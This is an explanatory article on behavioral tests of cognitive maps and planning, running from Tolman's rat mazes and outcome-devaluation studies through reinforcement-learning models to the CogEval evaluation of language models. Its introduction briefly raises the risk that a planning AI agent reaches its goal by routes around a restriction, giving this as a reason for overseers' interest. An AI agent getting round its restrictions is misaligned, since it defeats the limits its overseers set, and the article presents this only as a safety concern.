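# Behavioral tests of cognitive maps and goal-directed planning in language models

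## Cognitive maps, goals and habits in animal and human experiments

Behavioral tests of cognitive maps and goal-directed planning use a learner's choices to find out how it selects its actions. A rat that knows the layout of a maze and a rat that has learned only a sequence of turns will run the same route to the same food, so an observer cannot tell them apart as long as nothing changes. The experimenter therefore moves the food, makes it less appealing, or blocks the usual path, and then observes the animal's next choice before it has had time to learn from the change.

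Psychologists developed these tests with rats from the 1920s onward and later adapted them for people. Since 2022, researchers have given versions of them to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. An agent that repeats whatever its training rewarded may carry on after the result has become useless or harmful, whereas an agent that works out consequences can reach its goal by routes that nobody trained or checked, including routes around a restriction. People who build or oversee such agents want to know which kind of control an agent uses, because the two call for different safeguards.

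### Rats in mazes

Researchers who studied maze learning in the early twentieth century agreed that rats make fewer wrong turns and reach the food sooner with practice, but they disagreed about why. The leading account was stimulus-response theory, which Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe as the bedrock of the period's psychology. In this theory, a rat forms connections between what it senses at a junction and the movement it makes there, and food at the end strengthens the connections that led to it. The theory requires no representation of the maze or the food in the rat's mind. The process was often compared to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

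Clark Hull at Yale, who strongly influenced the younger psychologist Kenneth Spence, wanted psychology to be as exact as physics. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts how Hull tied quantities such as "habit strength" and "drive" to observable events so that he could calculate the probability of each response on each trial. He deliberately used very simple set-ups because he expected the same connections to explain complicated behavior later.

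Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, proposed instead that the rats form a field map of their surroundings. Researchers now usually call this a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places, states or items are connected, which its owner can use to take new routes or make new inferences.

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported the first result that was hard to reconcile with the switchboard account of learning. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a dead end. One group found food in the goal box every time, and its errors fell steadily. A second group found the box empty for six days and ate only later, in the home cage. Food appeared in the box on day seven for this group and on day three for a third group. Until then, the rats in both groups kept entering dead ends and seemed to be learning very little. Within a day or so of their first meal in the maze, their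 errors dropped almost to the level of the rats that had been fed there from the start.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a longer maze of 14 junctions. Some rats found food every day and some never did. The critical group found food only from day 11, and on day 12 it made about as few errors as the rats that had been rewarded for eleven days. If only food strengthened correct turns, the critical group should have improved from day 11 at the pace of beginners. Blodgett called this latent learning, which means learning something that has no use for the current task or reward and that shows later, when it becomes useful.

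Other versions varied the animal's needs instead of the food. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but hurried to the right place when the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty. Latent learning also extends to the properties of a reward. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When the rats later ran short of salt, those that had received sodium pressed more vigorously, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty when they had no need for salt.

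These experiments refute the simplest form of stimulus-response theory but are weaker evidence against richer forms. Being lifted out of the maze and taken home may itself be a small reward, in which case the "unrewarded" rats were strengthening some connections all along. A theory in which the available incentive governs how vigorously an animal performs can also explain a sudden improvement without a map. Popular accounts tend to omit these explanations. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found persistent errors in how they present latent learning. The usual view that Tolman's 1948 essay "Cognitive maps in rats and men" marks a break with behaviorism is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this view reads later psychology back into the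 text.

A cognitive map should also allow new routes, and two of Tolman's mazes tested this. In the better-known one, from 1946, rats learned to cross a round table and enter an alley that led, by several turns, to food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and surrounded the table with a fan of new paths. According to a public-radio account by WVAS (2013), a rat that had learned only reinforced movements should choose the path most like the old one, number 9 or 10, right beside it, while a rat with a map should choose something like number 6, which pointed toward the food. A little over a third of the rats took path 6, more than took any other, so the account overstates the result when it says the rats did exactly what a map would predict. A lamp near the food may also have guided them.

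The other maze posed what is now called a detour task, which blocks a known route so that the animal must find another. Three routes of increasing length ran from the start to the food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. The rats learned to prefer the shortest route and to take the middle one if the early part of the shortest was blocked. Then Tolman and Honzik put the barrier in the shared stretch. A rat that backed out and tried the routes in order of preference would take the middle one next and run into the same barrier. Most rats went straight to the longest route. To make this choice, an animal has to register that the two shorter routes share a stretch, and a ranking of routes by past success does not contain that information.

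Tolman also observed that rats at a junction often hesitate and look back and forth between the options, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more are better learners, that the behavior fades as a route becomes familiar, and that damage to the hippocampus (a brain region central to memory and navigation) abolishes it. The fading suggested early on that an animal might start by using a cognitive map and later rely on a more automatic process.

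However, success in a maze may not reflect a general ability to weigh the consequences of actions. Animals may have specialized abilities for processing geometry or may simply be drawn toward places and cues associated with food, and it is hard to control what a moving animal sees. The next generation of experimenters therefore replaced the maze with a box containing a lever.

### Spoiling the reward

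The lever experiments test whether a rat presses because it expects a particular food and wants it, or because past food rewards have made pressing a habit. They use outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward worthless after the animal has learned to earn it, then tests the action without feedback.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the other. The experimenters then devalued one food for each group, giving one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. The standard method is to let the rat eat the food and then make it ill with an injection of lithium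 chloride. Finally, the rats were given the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

Because the design included a second food, both groups had acquired an aversion to something they had eaten during training. Illness or a general distaste for the situation therefore cannot explain why one group pressed the lever less. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they had become averse to was the one the lever had delivered.

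The test has to take place without food, a condition psychologists call extinction, so that the rat can learn nothing new about what the lever produces. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed purely from habit would get one, find it disgusting, and press less from then on, just as a reasoning rat would. If a rat in extinction presses less than the control rats from the start, it must have combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. Pressing declines in every group when the food stops coming, so the evidence is the difference between groups.

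*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows that including the reward in the test can change the conclusion. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Half of them received lithium chloride, which causes illness, right after a session with the sugar. The other half received it six hours later, a delay long enough to leave the value of the sugar intact. In an extinction test the next day, when no sugar was delivered, the first group performed the second action, the one closer to the reward, less than the controls did, but performed the first action as often. When the sugar was returned in a later session, the first group started at the same rate as the controls but quickly cut down on both actions. That session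 alone would have suggested that the whole sequence depended on the value of the sugar.

In a further experiment from the same paper, some of the rats tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test, and these rats did reduce the first action. Balleine and colleagues take this to mean that a rat sometimes has to experience the food as unpleasant before its new value can affect an action remote from the food. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation effects without this tasting, though, and the distance between action and reward may explain the difference. Either way, a rat may keep pressing because it has not yet learned that the food is bad, rather than out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experiments on people have a similar problem, because researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when devaluation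 does not make the outcome fully worthless.

### Two criteria, and what long training does

This work led researchers to define an action as goal-directed if it depends on both a belief that it causes an outcome and the current value of that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Devaluing the outcome tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, the experimenter can break the causal link between the action and the outcome. For example, a rat that has learned to press for food begins to receive the same food just as often when it does not press. If the rat's pressing is goal-directed, it presses less.

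Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these predictions to the old dispute. If animals learn which action brings which outcome, as Tolman held, they should respond both to a change in the outcome's value and to a change in the link between action and outcome. Edward Thorndike's rule, by which reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response, implies that they should respond to neither, because once the connection exists, the situation triggers the response regardless of the outcome. An action triggered by a situation and insensitive to the current value of its outcome is a habit.

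Rats show both goal-directed behavior and habits. In early experiments by Adams, which *Investigating habits* reviews, rats whose training stopped soon after they mastered the task pressed the lever less once the food was made unappealing. With much longer training, rats can lose this sensitivity and keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse if offered it.

The evidence does not support a general law that practice makes habits, because the schedule of rewards also matters a great deal. Habits appear most readily on interval schedules, where a press is rewarded only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns hardly anything extra. On ratio schedules, the reward depends on the number of presses. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that goal-directed control survived long training on such schedules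 and even appeared to grow.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports a more surprising exception on an interval schedule. His group trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the food lost its value. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit. Predictability seems to explain the difference. On the original schedule, only about half of the tones brought any food. Habits formed when the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring food, but not when a random half did. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once it can predict the reward. He adds that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control. Attempts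 to produce habits in people through repetition alone have often failed, including in five experiments reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

Sensitivity to devaluation is positive evidence that the outcome's value guides the action, but insensitivity doesn't establish a habit, because a rat can also be insensitive when it is confused or inattentive. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that demonstrating a habit is harder than the simple definition suggests. In rats, the case for two kinds of control rests partly on studies of brain damage. According to Dolan and Dayan, damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, leaves rats goal-directed even after long training, while damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum makes them habitual early in training. These opposite effects would be odd if habit were only a failure of goal-directed control.

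### Planning, stored values and something in between

These experiments show when behavior is goal-directed, but not what computation produces it. Candidate computations came from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring reward. In reinforcement learning, a learner is in some state, such as a place or a situation, takes an action, and moves to another state. Transitions describe which action leads where, and some states bring reward.

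Model-based control means choosing an action by predicting its consequences with a model of the environment. The learner stores the transitions between states and the rewards. To decide, it runs the model forward ("left takes me to the corridor, the corridor to the food") and compares the results. This method is flexible but takes a lot of computation. The number of possible futures multiplies with every step the learner looks ahead, so the method becomes slow in large environments.

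Model-free control means choosing an action by a stored value learned from past reward, without considering the action's consequences. The learner stores a value for each action in each state. After each action, it adjusts that action's value toward the sum of the immediate reward and the stored value of the state it reached. Over many trials, a reward comes to affect the values of the earlier actions that lead to it. Choosing is then quick, since the learner only has to look up the action with the highest value. But the value doesn't record which food it came from or which path led to that food.

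*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why the difference between model-based and model-free learning matters when the world changes. When a corridor is blocked, a learner with a model can remove that one connection and keep the rest. A model-free learner has to correct the stored value of every action that used to lead through the corridor, one after another, from new experience.

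In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that these two methods underlie the two kinds of behavior in rats, with model-based control producing goal-directed action and model-free control producing habit. They placed the first in the prefrontal cortex and the second in the dorsolateral striatum. They suggested that when the two systems disagree, the brain relies on the less uncertain one. Early in training, the model-based system has the advantage because it makes better use of limited experience. Stored values are unreliable at first but improve with repetition, while computing through a long chain of steps introduces errors. On this account, rats become habitual with practice because the model-free method, which takes less computation, has become reliable.

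The proposal gave the field a common vocabulary, and many writers now treat "goal-directed" and "model-based" as synonyms, though their meanings differ slightly. "Goal-directed" describes how behavior responds to two kinds of change, while "model-based" describes a way of computing. A third way of computing, the successor representation, falls between the model-based and model-free ones. It is a stored prediction of which states will follow the current one, and how soon, if the learner behaves as usual. To decide, the learner looks up these predictions and combines them with current rewards to get values, without stepping through a model.

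A commuter walks down Mill Street every morning because there is a good café at the end. Her model-free version has stored only that Mill Street is worth taking. Her model-based version can think through the turns, the café and the coffee. Her successor version has stored that Mill Street usually ends at the café and, separately, that the café is good. If she hears that the coffee is now terrible, both the model-based and the successor commuter will switch streets the same day. This is reward revaluation, in which the value of a goal state changes while the connections between states stay the same. If she hears instead that roadworks now divert Mill Street to the ring road, only the model-based commuter can adjust at once. This is transition revaluation, in which the connections change but the rewards don't. The successor version still predicts the café because it learned that prediction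 from the old route. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, describe the same quick adaptation to changed rewards and slow adaptation to changed consequences.

A devaluation test can show that the value of an outcome guides a rat's behavior, but not that the rat plans. A rat with a cached prediction of where a lever leads could also stop pressing it once the food is spoiled, without planning. Telling these two kinds of learner apart requires changing the connections between places, as in Tolman's detour maze, and predicting numerically what each learner would do. The maze must be small enough to calculate those predictions exactly.

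### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A language model is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text before it, called its context. The context includes the user's request and any record of the model's own earlier actions. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers inside the network that persist between conversations. In ordinary use, the context changes with every exchange while the weights stay the same, which matters for every attempt to give language models these tests.

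When a researcher says that a model has "learned" a maze, the model may have gained that knowledge in one of three ways. The researcher may have described the maze in the prompt, listing which room leads to which and where the reward is. The model may have moved through the maze step by step, with each move and its result added to the context for it to read. Or someone may have trained the model on experience of the maze and then removed that experience from the context, leaving only what the weights retained.

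Rats are never given a description of the maze. Blodgett's animals had to find the dead ends by walking into them, and on day seven they relied on what they remembered from the previous six days. An animal experiment therefore corresponds most closely to giving a model a record of trials or having it learn the maze in its weights. Even the record is a loose match, because a model can reread every past trial word for word. A description supplies the map, which removes much of what Tolman wanted to test. It still allows a fair test of whether the model can plan with a map, but not of whether it would have formed one from experience.

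*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much it matters whether a model learned a fact in training or has it in context. A model trained on the statement that Plato taught Aristotle learns to say whom Plato taught. If it is later asked who taught Aristotle, without the statement in context, it may fail, although the answer follows directly. The same model reverses the statement easily when it is in context. Lampinen and colleagues compare this with Blodgett's rats. They think training tends to store what the task required, in a form tied to that task, and often leaves out what the same experience would imply for a later task. They acknowledge exceptions in which models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success rates.

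The same model can thus pass a test of latent learning when the experience is in its context and fail it when the experience is in its weights. These two cases are harder to tell apart in many agents, because the software around them saves notes from earlier sessions and pastes them back into the context. Such an agent may seem to remember a maze when it is rereading notes about it.

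## What three kinds of learner do in the same six-room maze

The differences between model-free control, the successor representation and model-based control are easiest to see in a maze small enough to work through by hand. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes such a maze in a prompt for language models. A lobby has two doors. One leads to room 1, then room 3, then room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. The other leads to room 2, then room 4, then room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. After opening a chest, the learner starts again in the lobby, the only place where it has a choice.

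Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards that are further in the future. Both chests are three moves away, so the calculations below omit discounting and treat a dollar in a chest as worth a full dollar in the lobby.

### How each learner values the two doors

A model-free learner stores a value, Q, for each action in each room. Suppose it takes action a in room s, receives reward r and arrives in room s′. It then corrects the stored value with a rule called Q-learning:

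Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, and "max" picks the highest value stored for any action in the next room. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which the step turned out better or worse than its stored value. If α is 0.5 and every value starts at zero, the first trip to room 6 raises only the value of the last door, to 25. On the second trip, the value of the door from room 2 to room 4 rises to 12.5, and on the third, the value of the lobby door to room 2 rises to 6.25. After many trips along both routes, the lobby door to room 1 has a value of 10 and the door to room 2 a value of 50.

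A successor learner stores two things. One is a table of rewards, R(x), for each room x. The other is M(s, a, x), the number of future visits to room x that it expects after taking action a in room s, provided it behaves as usual from then on. It multiplies expected visits by rewards and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = sum over all rooms x of M(s, a, x) × R(x)

It learns M much as the model-free learner learns Q, except that it counts visits instead of rewards. As Carvalho and colleagues set out, the learner has a separate prediction error for every room it might visit:

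M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α × [1(s′ = x) + M(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

Here 1(s′ = x) equals 1 if the learner has just arrived in room x and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action it takes next. After training, the learner predicts that taking the lobby door to room 1 will lead to one visit each to rooms 1, 3 and 5, so that door's value is 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. The other door's value, calculated the same way, is 50.

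The model-based learner, or planner, stores the same table of rewards but only single steps between rooms: room 1 leads to room 3, room 3 leads to room 5, and so on. When it has to choose, it chains these steps together with the rule

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s′) + V(s′)]

where V(s) is the most it can still earn from room s. This also gives 10 for the first door and 50 for the second, so all three learners go to room 2.

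### Changing one thing in the maze

In each of the following tests, the learner starts fully trained in the original maze. The experimenter then places it in one of the later rooms, so that it experiences the change there without walking in from the lobby. The experimenter repeats this until what the learner has stored about those rooms is correct. The learner then returns to the lobby and makes one choice without feedback.

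For reward revaluation, the experimenter puts the learner in room 3. It walks into room 5 and finds 100 dollars, while room 6 still holds 50. The model-free learner updates only the value of the door it just used, from room 3 to room 5. The values for room 1 and the lobby stay at 10, so it picks room 2. The successor learner updates R(5) to 100. Its lobby entry already predicts a visit to room 5, so the door to room 1 is now worth 100 and it switches. The planner makes the same change to its reward table and also switches.

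In transition revaluation, the chests keep their original contents, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The model-free learner corrects its values for the doors in rooms 3 and 4, but not its lobby values. The successor learner corrects its predictions for rooms 3 and 4. It still predicts that the first lobby door leads to room 5 and the second to room 6, because it would have to walk from the lobby again to correct those predictions. Its reward table is also unchanged, so it still calculates 10 and 50 dollars for the two doors and picks room 2. The planner replaces two single steps in its table. When it chains the steps together, it finds that the first door leads to 50 dollars and the second to 10, so it picks room 1.

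A locked door gives a simple detour task. The learner is in room 4 when it finds the door to room 6 locked, and the trip ends without money. No other route leads to room 6, but the route to room 5 is still open. The model-free and successor learners both correct what they store about room 4, but their lobby values remain 10 and 50, so they set off toward the locked door again. The planner removes the step from room 4 to room 6 and takes the 10 dollars.

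A successor learner also fails after some changes in reward. Suppose room 1 has a side door to an empty room 7, which the learner tried early in training and then stopped using. Later the experimenter puts the learner in room 7, where it finds 100 dollars. The successor learner records the reward, but it expects zero visits to room 7 from the lobby, so it multiplies 100 dollars by zero and gets zero. The planner still has the side door in its table, so it finds the route to the money. Researchers call this kind of change policy revaluation, because the learner has to change its usual behavior, or policy, in a later room to get the new reward.

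The table gives each learner's values for the lobby doors to rooms 1 and 2, in that order, followed by its choice. After every change, room 1 is the better choice. The third row is a devaluation test, in which the learner finds out that the money in room 6 is counterfeit.

| Situation | Model-free learner | Successor learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 50: room 2 |
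| Room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 10, 50: room 2 | 100, 50: room 1 | 100, 50: room 1 |
| The money in room 6 is worthless | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 0: room 1 | 10, 0: room 1 |
| Room 3 leads to 6, room 4 to 5 | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 50: room 2 | 50, 10: room 1 |
| The door from room 4 to 6 is locked | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 0: room 1 |
| 100 dollars behind an unused side door | 10, 50: room 2 | 10, 50: room 2 | 100, 50: room 1 |

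These predictions apply only to the first choice. If the learners could keep walking from the lobby to the locked door, the two that fail would eventually correct themselves. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the lobby door to room 2 falls below 10 on the fifth failed trip. An experimenter who averaged the scores from twenty trips would find that all three learners coped with the detour, one faster than the others.

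Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated such tests in larger grid mazes. In their version of Tolman's detour, they repeatedly placed a successor learner beside a new barrier. It corrected its predictions for that spot but not for the path leading there, so from the starting position it still headed for the barrier. They tried a wide range of settings, such as different learning rates, and found none that let a learner pass a test it had failed, though poor settings could make a capable learner fail. Passing the transition test therefore rules out the plain model-free and successor learners, but failing it does not rule out a planner that learns badly.

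### Why devaluation cannot identify a planner

The counterfeit-money test has the same structure as the lever experiments with rats. The successor learner and the planner respond to it in the same way, so a rat that stops pressing the lever for a spoiled food could be either kind of learner.

Latent learning is weak evidence for planning for the same reason. Russek and colleagues let a simulated successor learner wander at random through a maze without rewards, then placed it repeatedly at a newly rewarded spot. On its first trip from the start, it took the shortest path. It had already learned from wandering which places tend to follow which, so it only needed to learn where the reward was.

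The other test of goal-directed action, in which food begins to arrive just as often without a press, does not separate a successor learner from a planner either. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, point out that the change in this test happens close to the action. The rat experiences the new arrangement at the lever, where it makes its choice, so a successor learner can correct the relevant prediction directly. It can therefore satisfy both the belief criterion and the desire criterion for goal-directed action. To tell the two learners apart, the experimenter has to change a connection further along the route and prevent the learner from experiencing the whole route again before the test.

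### Replaying old experience

Even this separation depends on what the learner does between trips. In computer scientist Richard Sutton's Dyna method, a learner goes back over stored experiences while resting and updates its values as if those experiences were happening again.

The model-free learner that has just found 100 dollars in room 5 values the door out of room 3 at 100 and each of the two doors before it at 10. During a rest, it recalls an old step from room 1 to room 3, and its usual update moves the value of that step toward 100. It then recalls stepping from the lobby into room 1 and updates that value too. After enough repetitions, it values the lobby door to room 1 at more than 50 and switches to that door, although it has not walked the route since the change. A successor learner can pass the transition test in the same way, by using its corrected prediction for room 3 to update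 its prediction for room 1 and then the lobby. It has to give more weight to recent memories, or recalling the old door from room 3 to room 5 would undo the correction.

In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, the model-free learner and the successor learner both passed the latent-learning, detour and policy tests when they had enough replay. The successor learner passed the policy test with 10,000 recalled steps. With too little replay, the model-free learner failed all three tests, while the successor learner still passed the latent-learning test. The failures in the table therefore apply only to learners that do not replay. A learner that makes the correct first choice after a transition change has combined the new connection with older knowledge, but it may have done so during a rest rather than when choosing.

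Shorter rests or a distracting task between trials should hurt a learner that depends on replay, whereas time pressure during a choice should hurt a planner. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* examined replay in 24 people who played thieves searching buildings for money. They learned which choices led to the most money, experienced a change in the later buildings, and then chose again from the start. The study concluded that replay helps people plan.

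### Which learner people resemble

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) looked for a successor representation in people by comparing reward changes with transition changes. Participants first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw each sequence only from the second image onward. In the reward condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the transition condition, the third images were swapped, and each kept its old reward. Finally, participants said which starting image they preferred.

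Both changes reverse the correct answer, and both require a participant to connect a starting image with something learned later. People adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers had traditionally treated success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning, but a plain planner should handle both changes equally well. A plain model-free learner should fail at both, and a mixture of the two would also do equally well in both conditions. A learner that uses a successor representation should adapt better to changed rewards, as people did.

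A planner could produce the same gap if it learned new rewards faster than new transitions. Policy revaluation can test this because it changes only a reward, so such a planner should adapt to it. In a 2017 study, people also did worse at policy revaluation than at ordinary reward revaluation, which favored the successor representation.

The newer experiment by Musial and colleagues supports only part of that result. They tested 520 alcohol drinkers on a ten-state task set in a virtual bar or apartment. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment offer the clearest comparison with the earlier work. They often adapted when rewards changed, but when transitions changed, they switched paths no more often than people switched by mistake in a control condition. But they handled policy revaluation as well as reward revaluation, which an ordinary successor learner should not do.

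Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have formed their predictions in the first few trials, when the task made them try every path, and then kept those predictions. A successor learner whose predictions assume equal use of both doors in room 1 predicts half a visit to room 5 and half to room 7. Once room 7 holds 100 dollars, the lobby door to room 1 is worth 5 + 50 = 55 dollars, more than the 50 dollars on the other side. This learner passes policy revaluation but still fails when the doors are swapped. Models of this kind fitted the choices somewhat better than a planner with two learning rates. Participants also chose about 47 milliseconds faster on average after transition changes than after reward changes, which would be surprising if they were working through the new connections step by step. But Musial and colleagues proposed this explanation only after seeing the results,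 and they accept that their data cannot rule out the planner.

Experiments that measure only one choice after a change also reveal little about how individuals differ. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) therefore had 100 people make repeated choices in a treasure game. On half of the trials, participants chose one of two islands and then one of two boats there. On the others, a randomly chosen boat came to them and revealed whether it carried treasure. A planner values an island by its better boat, while a successor learner weighs each boat by how often it has picked that boat. If a boat that a participant usually ignores turns out to carry treasure, a planner may therefore return to that boat's island, but a successor learner's choices change little. Most people mixed the two strategies, in proportions that differed from person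 to person. They relied less on the successor representation when their past choices became a poor guide to where they would go next.

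## Tests that describe the maze in the prompt

The six-room maze comes from CogEval, a 2023 study in which Momennejad and colleagues turned cognitive-map experiments into written questions for language models. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. A model reads which room leads to which and where the money is, reads about a change, and then names the room it would enter from the lobby. It never moves through the maze or gets feedback, so the questions test only planning with a map supplied in the prompt.

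### Six graphs and fifteen conditions

Momennejad and colleagues based each maze on a graph from an experiment with people. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections between them. The six-room maze is the smallest, with seven nodes, counting the lobby. Another seven-node graph is a tree, in which a route can branch more than once. A third doubles the depth of the six-room maze and makes some transitions random. The other three are community graphs, which have 15, 16 and 21 nodes grouped into clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Community graphs contain loops, and there are usually several routes to a goal.

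The nodes could stand for numbered rooms, for rooms without a helpful order, or for people connected by social ties. Changing the domain guards against accidental clues. In the six-room maze, for example, the odd-numbered rooms are all on one side and the even-numbered rooms on the other, so a model could pick the right door from the numbers alone. Momennejad and colleagues also mention object relations as a domain, but the statistical analysis in their supplement covers only the two kinds of rooms and social ties.

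Five of the 15 conditions ask for a route through an unchanged graph. Four of these ask for a route of one, two or three steps, or of a larger number that depends on the graph (the "n-step" condition). The fifth asks for the route to the largest reward. The other ten conditions change something first. Reward and transition revaluation make the same changes as in the worked example. Others test policy revaluation and a form of transition revaluation with random transitions. In the basic shortcut condition, a new door leads from the lobby to room 7, which leads straight to room 6. In the basic detour condition, rooms 7 and 8 offer a second way to room 6, and the usual door to room 6 is then blocked. Other versions let the model teleport.

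The researchers repeated the questions at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely next word. They planned to collect 30 answers per question and temperature from each of OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, and one from each of the other models, which included early versions of Claude and LLaMA. In practice, the number of repetitions per combination ranged from 1 to 30 and averaged 7.1.

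A model might also have read about the original experiments during training. Momennejad and colleagues considered this unlikely to help, because the people in those experiments had seen pictures or videos, not text. They also referred GPT-4 to specific figures in the original papers and asked it to explain the experiments and draw the maps, but it could not.

### GPT-4's scores

The table shows results for GPT-4, the strongest model overall, and GPT-3.5. A score is the share of correct answers in a dialogue, so 1.00 means no mistakes.

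| Condition | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, spread | GPT-3.5, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| n-step path | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Route to the largest reward | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
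| Transition revaluation, random transitions | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Shortcut, reasoning prompt | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut by portal | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Shortcut by portal, reasoning prompt | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Detour with teleporting | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The study labels the spread as a standard error, which measures how precisely an average is known. But the numbers only make sense as standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores differ. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so even with only four scores, a standard error of 0.40 would imply a standard deviation of 0.80, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. Google's Bard averages 0.25 on two-step paths with a spread of 0.50, which is exactly the standard deviation for one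 success in four attempts. As standard deviations, the figures mean that GPT-4 did very well on some versions of a task and very badly on others.

Momennejad and colleagues tested what affected the scores with a logistic regression, which predicted the chance of a correct answer from the graph, domain, condition, language model and temperature. Adding the graph improved the fit most, with a chi-squared value of 3,432, followed by the language model (2,358), the condition (2,080) and the domain (459, though the study's main text gives 304). Temperature made no detectable difference. This ranking is rough because each value depends on which factors were already in the regression. Graph and condition also interacted strongly, so a condition that was easy in one graph could be hard in another, which the averages in the table don't show.

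GPT-4's revaluation scores do not match the pattern expected of any of the three learners. A planner should handle reward, transition and policy revaluation equally well, and a successor learner should handle only reward revaluation. GPT-4 scored 0.67 on reward, 0.60 on transition and 0.21 on policy revaluation. But policy revaluation requires a route with at least two choices, and the six-room maze has only one. The low policy score must therefore come from other graphs, which may have been harder.

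GPT-4 also scored only 0.58 at finding the best reward before anything had changed. The people in the original experiments had to show signs of learning before they were tested, and a rat has to press the lever reliably before its food is spoiled. CogEval has no such requirement, so when a model gives a wrong answer after a change, it may have failed to adapt or may never have solved the original maze.

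Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model could pass without using the map. In all ten conditions with a change, the best response is a new choice, so a model could succeed by switching whenever the prompt announces a change. Adding some changes that leave the best room the same would detect this strategy. Guessing also has a good chance of success in the six-room maze, where the model chooses between only two doors.

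### Routes written out in the prompt

Momennejad and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the idea of emergent planning, an ability to plan without special training or added tools. They suspect the models solved the small mazes by retrieval. The prompt for the six-room maze describes both routes in walking order, from the lobby to the chest. A model can find the larger sum of money, go back to the start of that route's description and name the room given there. After a change, it only has to alter one step of a route it has already read. For the more complex graphs, the prompt lists connections one by one, and the model has to put the route together itself.

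The retrieval objection is strongest for the original maze and for reward revaluation, where the model only has to compare two sums and find where each route begins. It is weaker for transition revaluation. The written route through room 1 still ends at 10 dollars, so a model that retrieves it whole will choose the wrong door. Answering correctly takes a very short piece of planning, in which the model connects three facts from different places in the prompt: room 1 leads to room 3, room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 6 holds 50 dollars.

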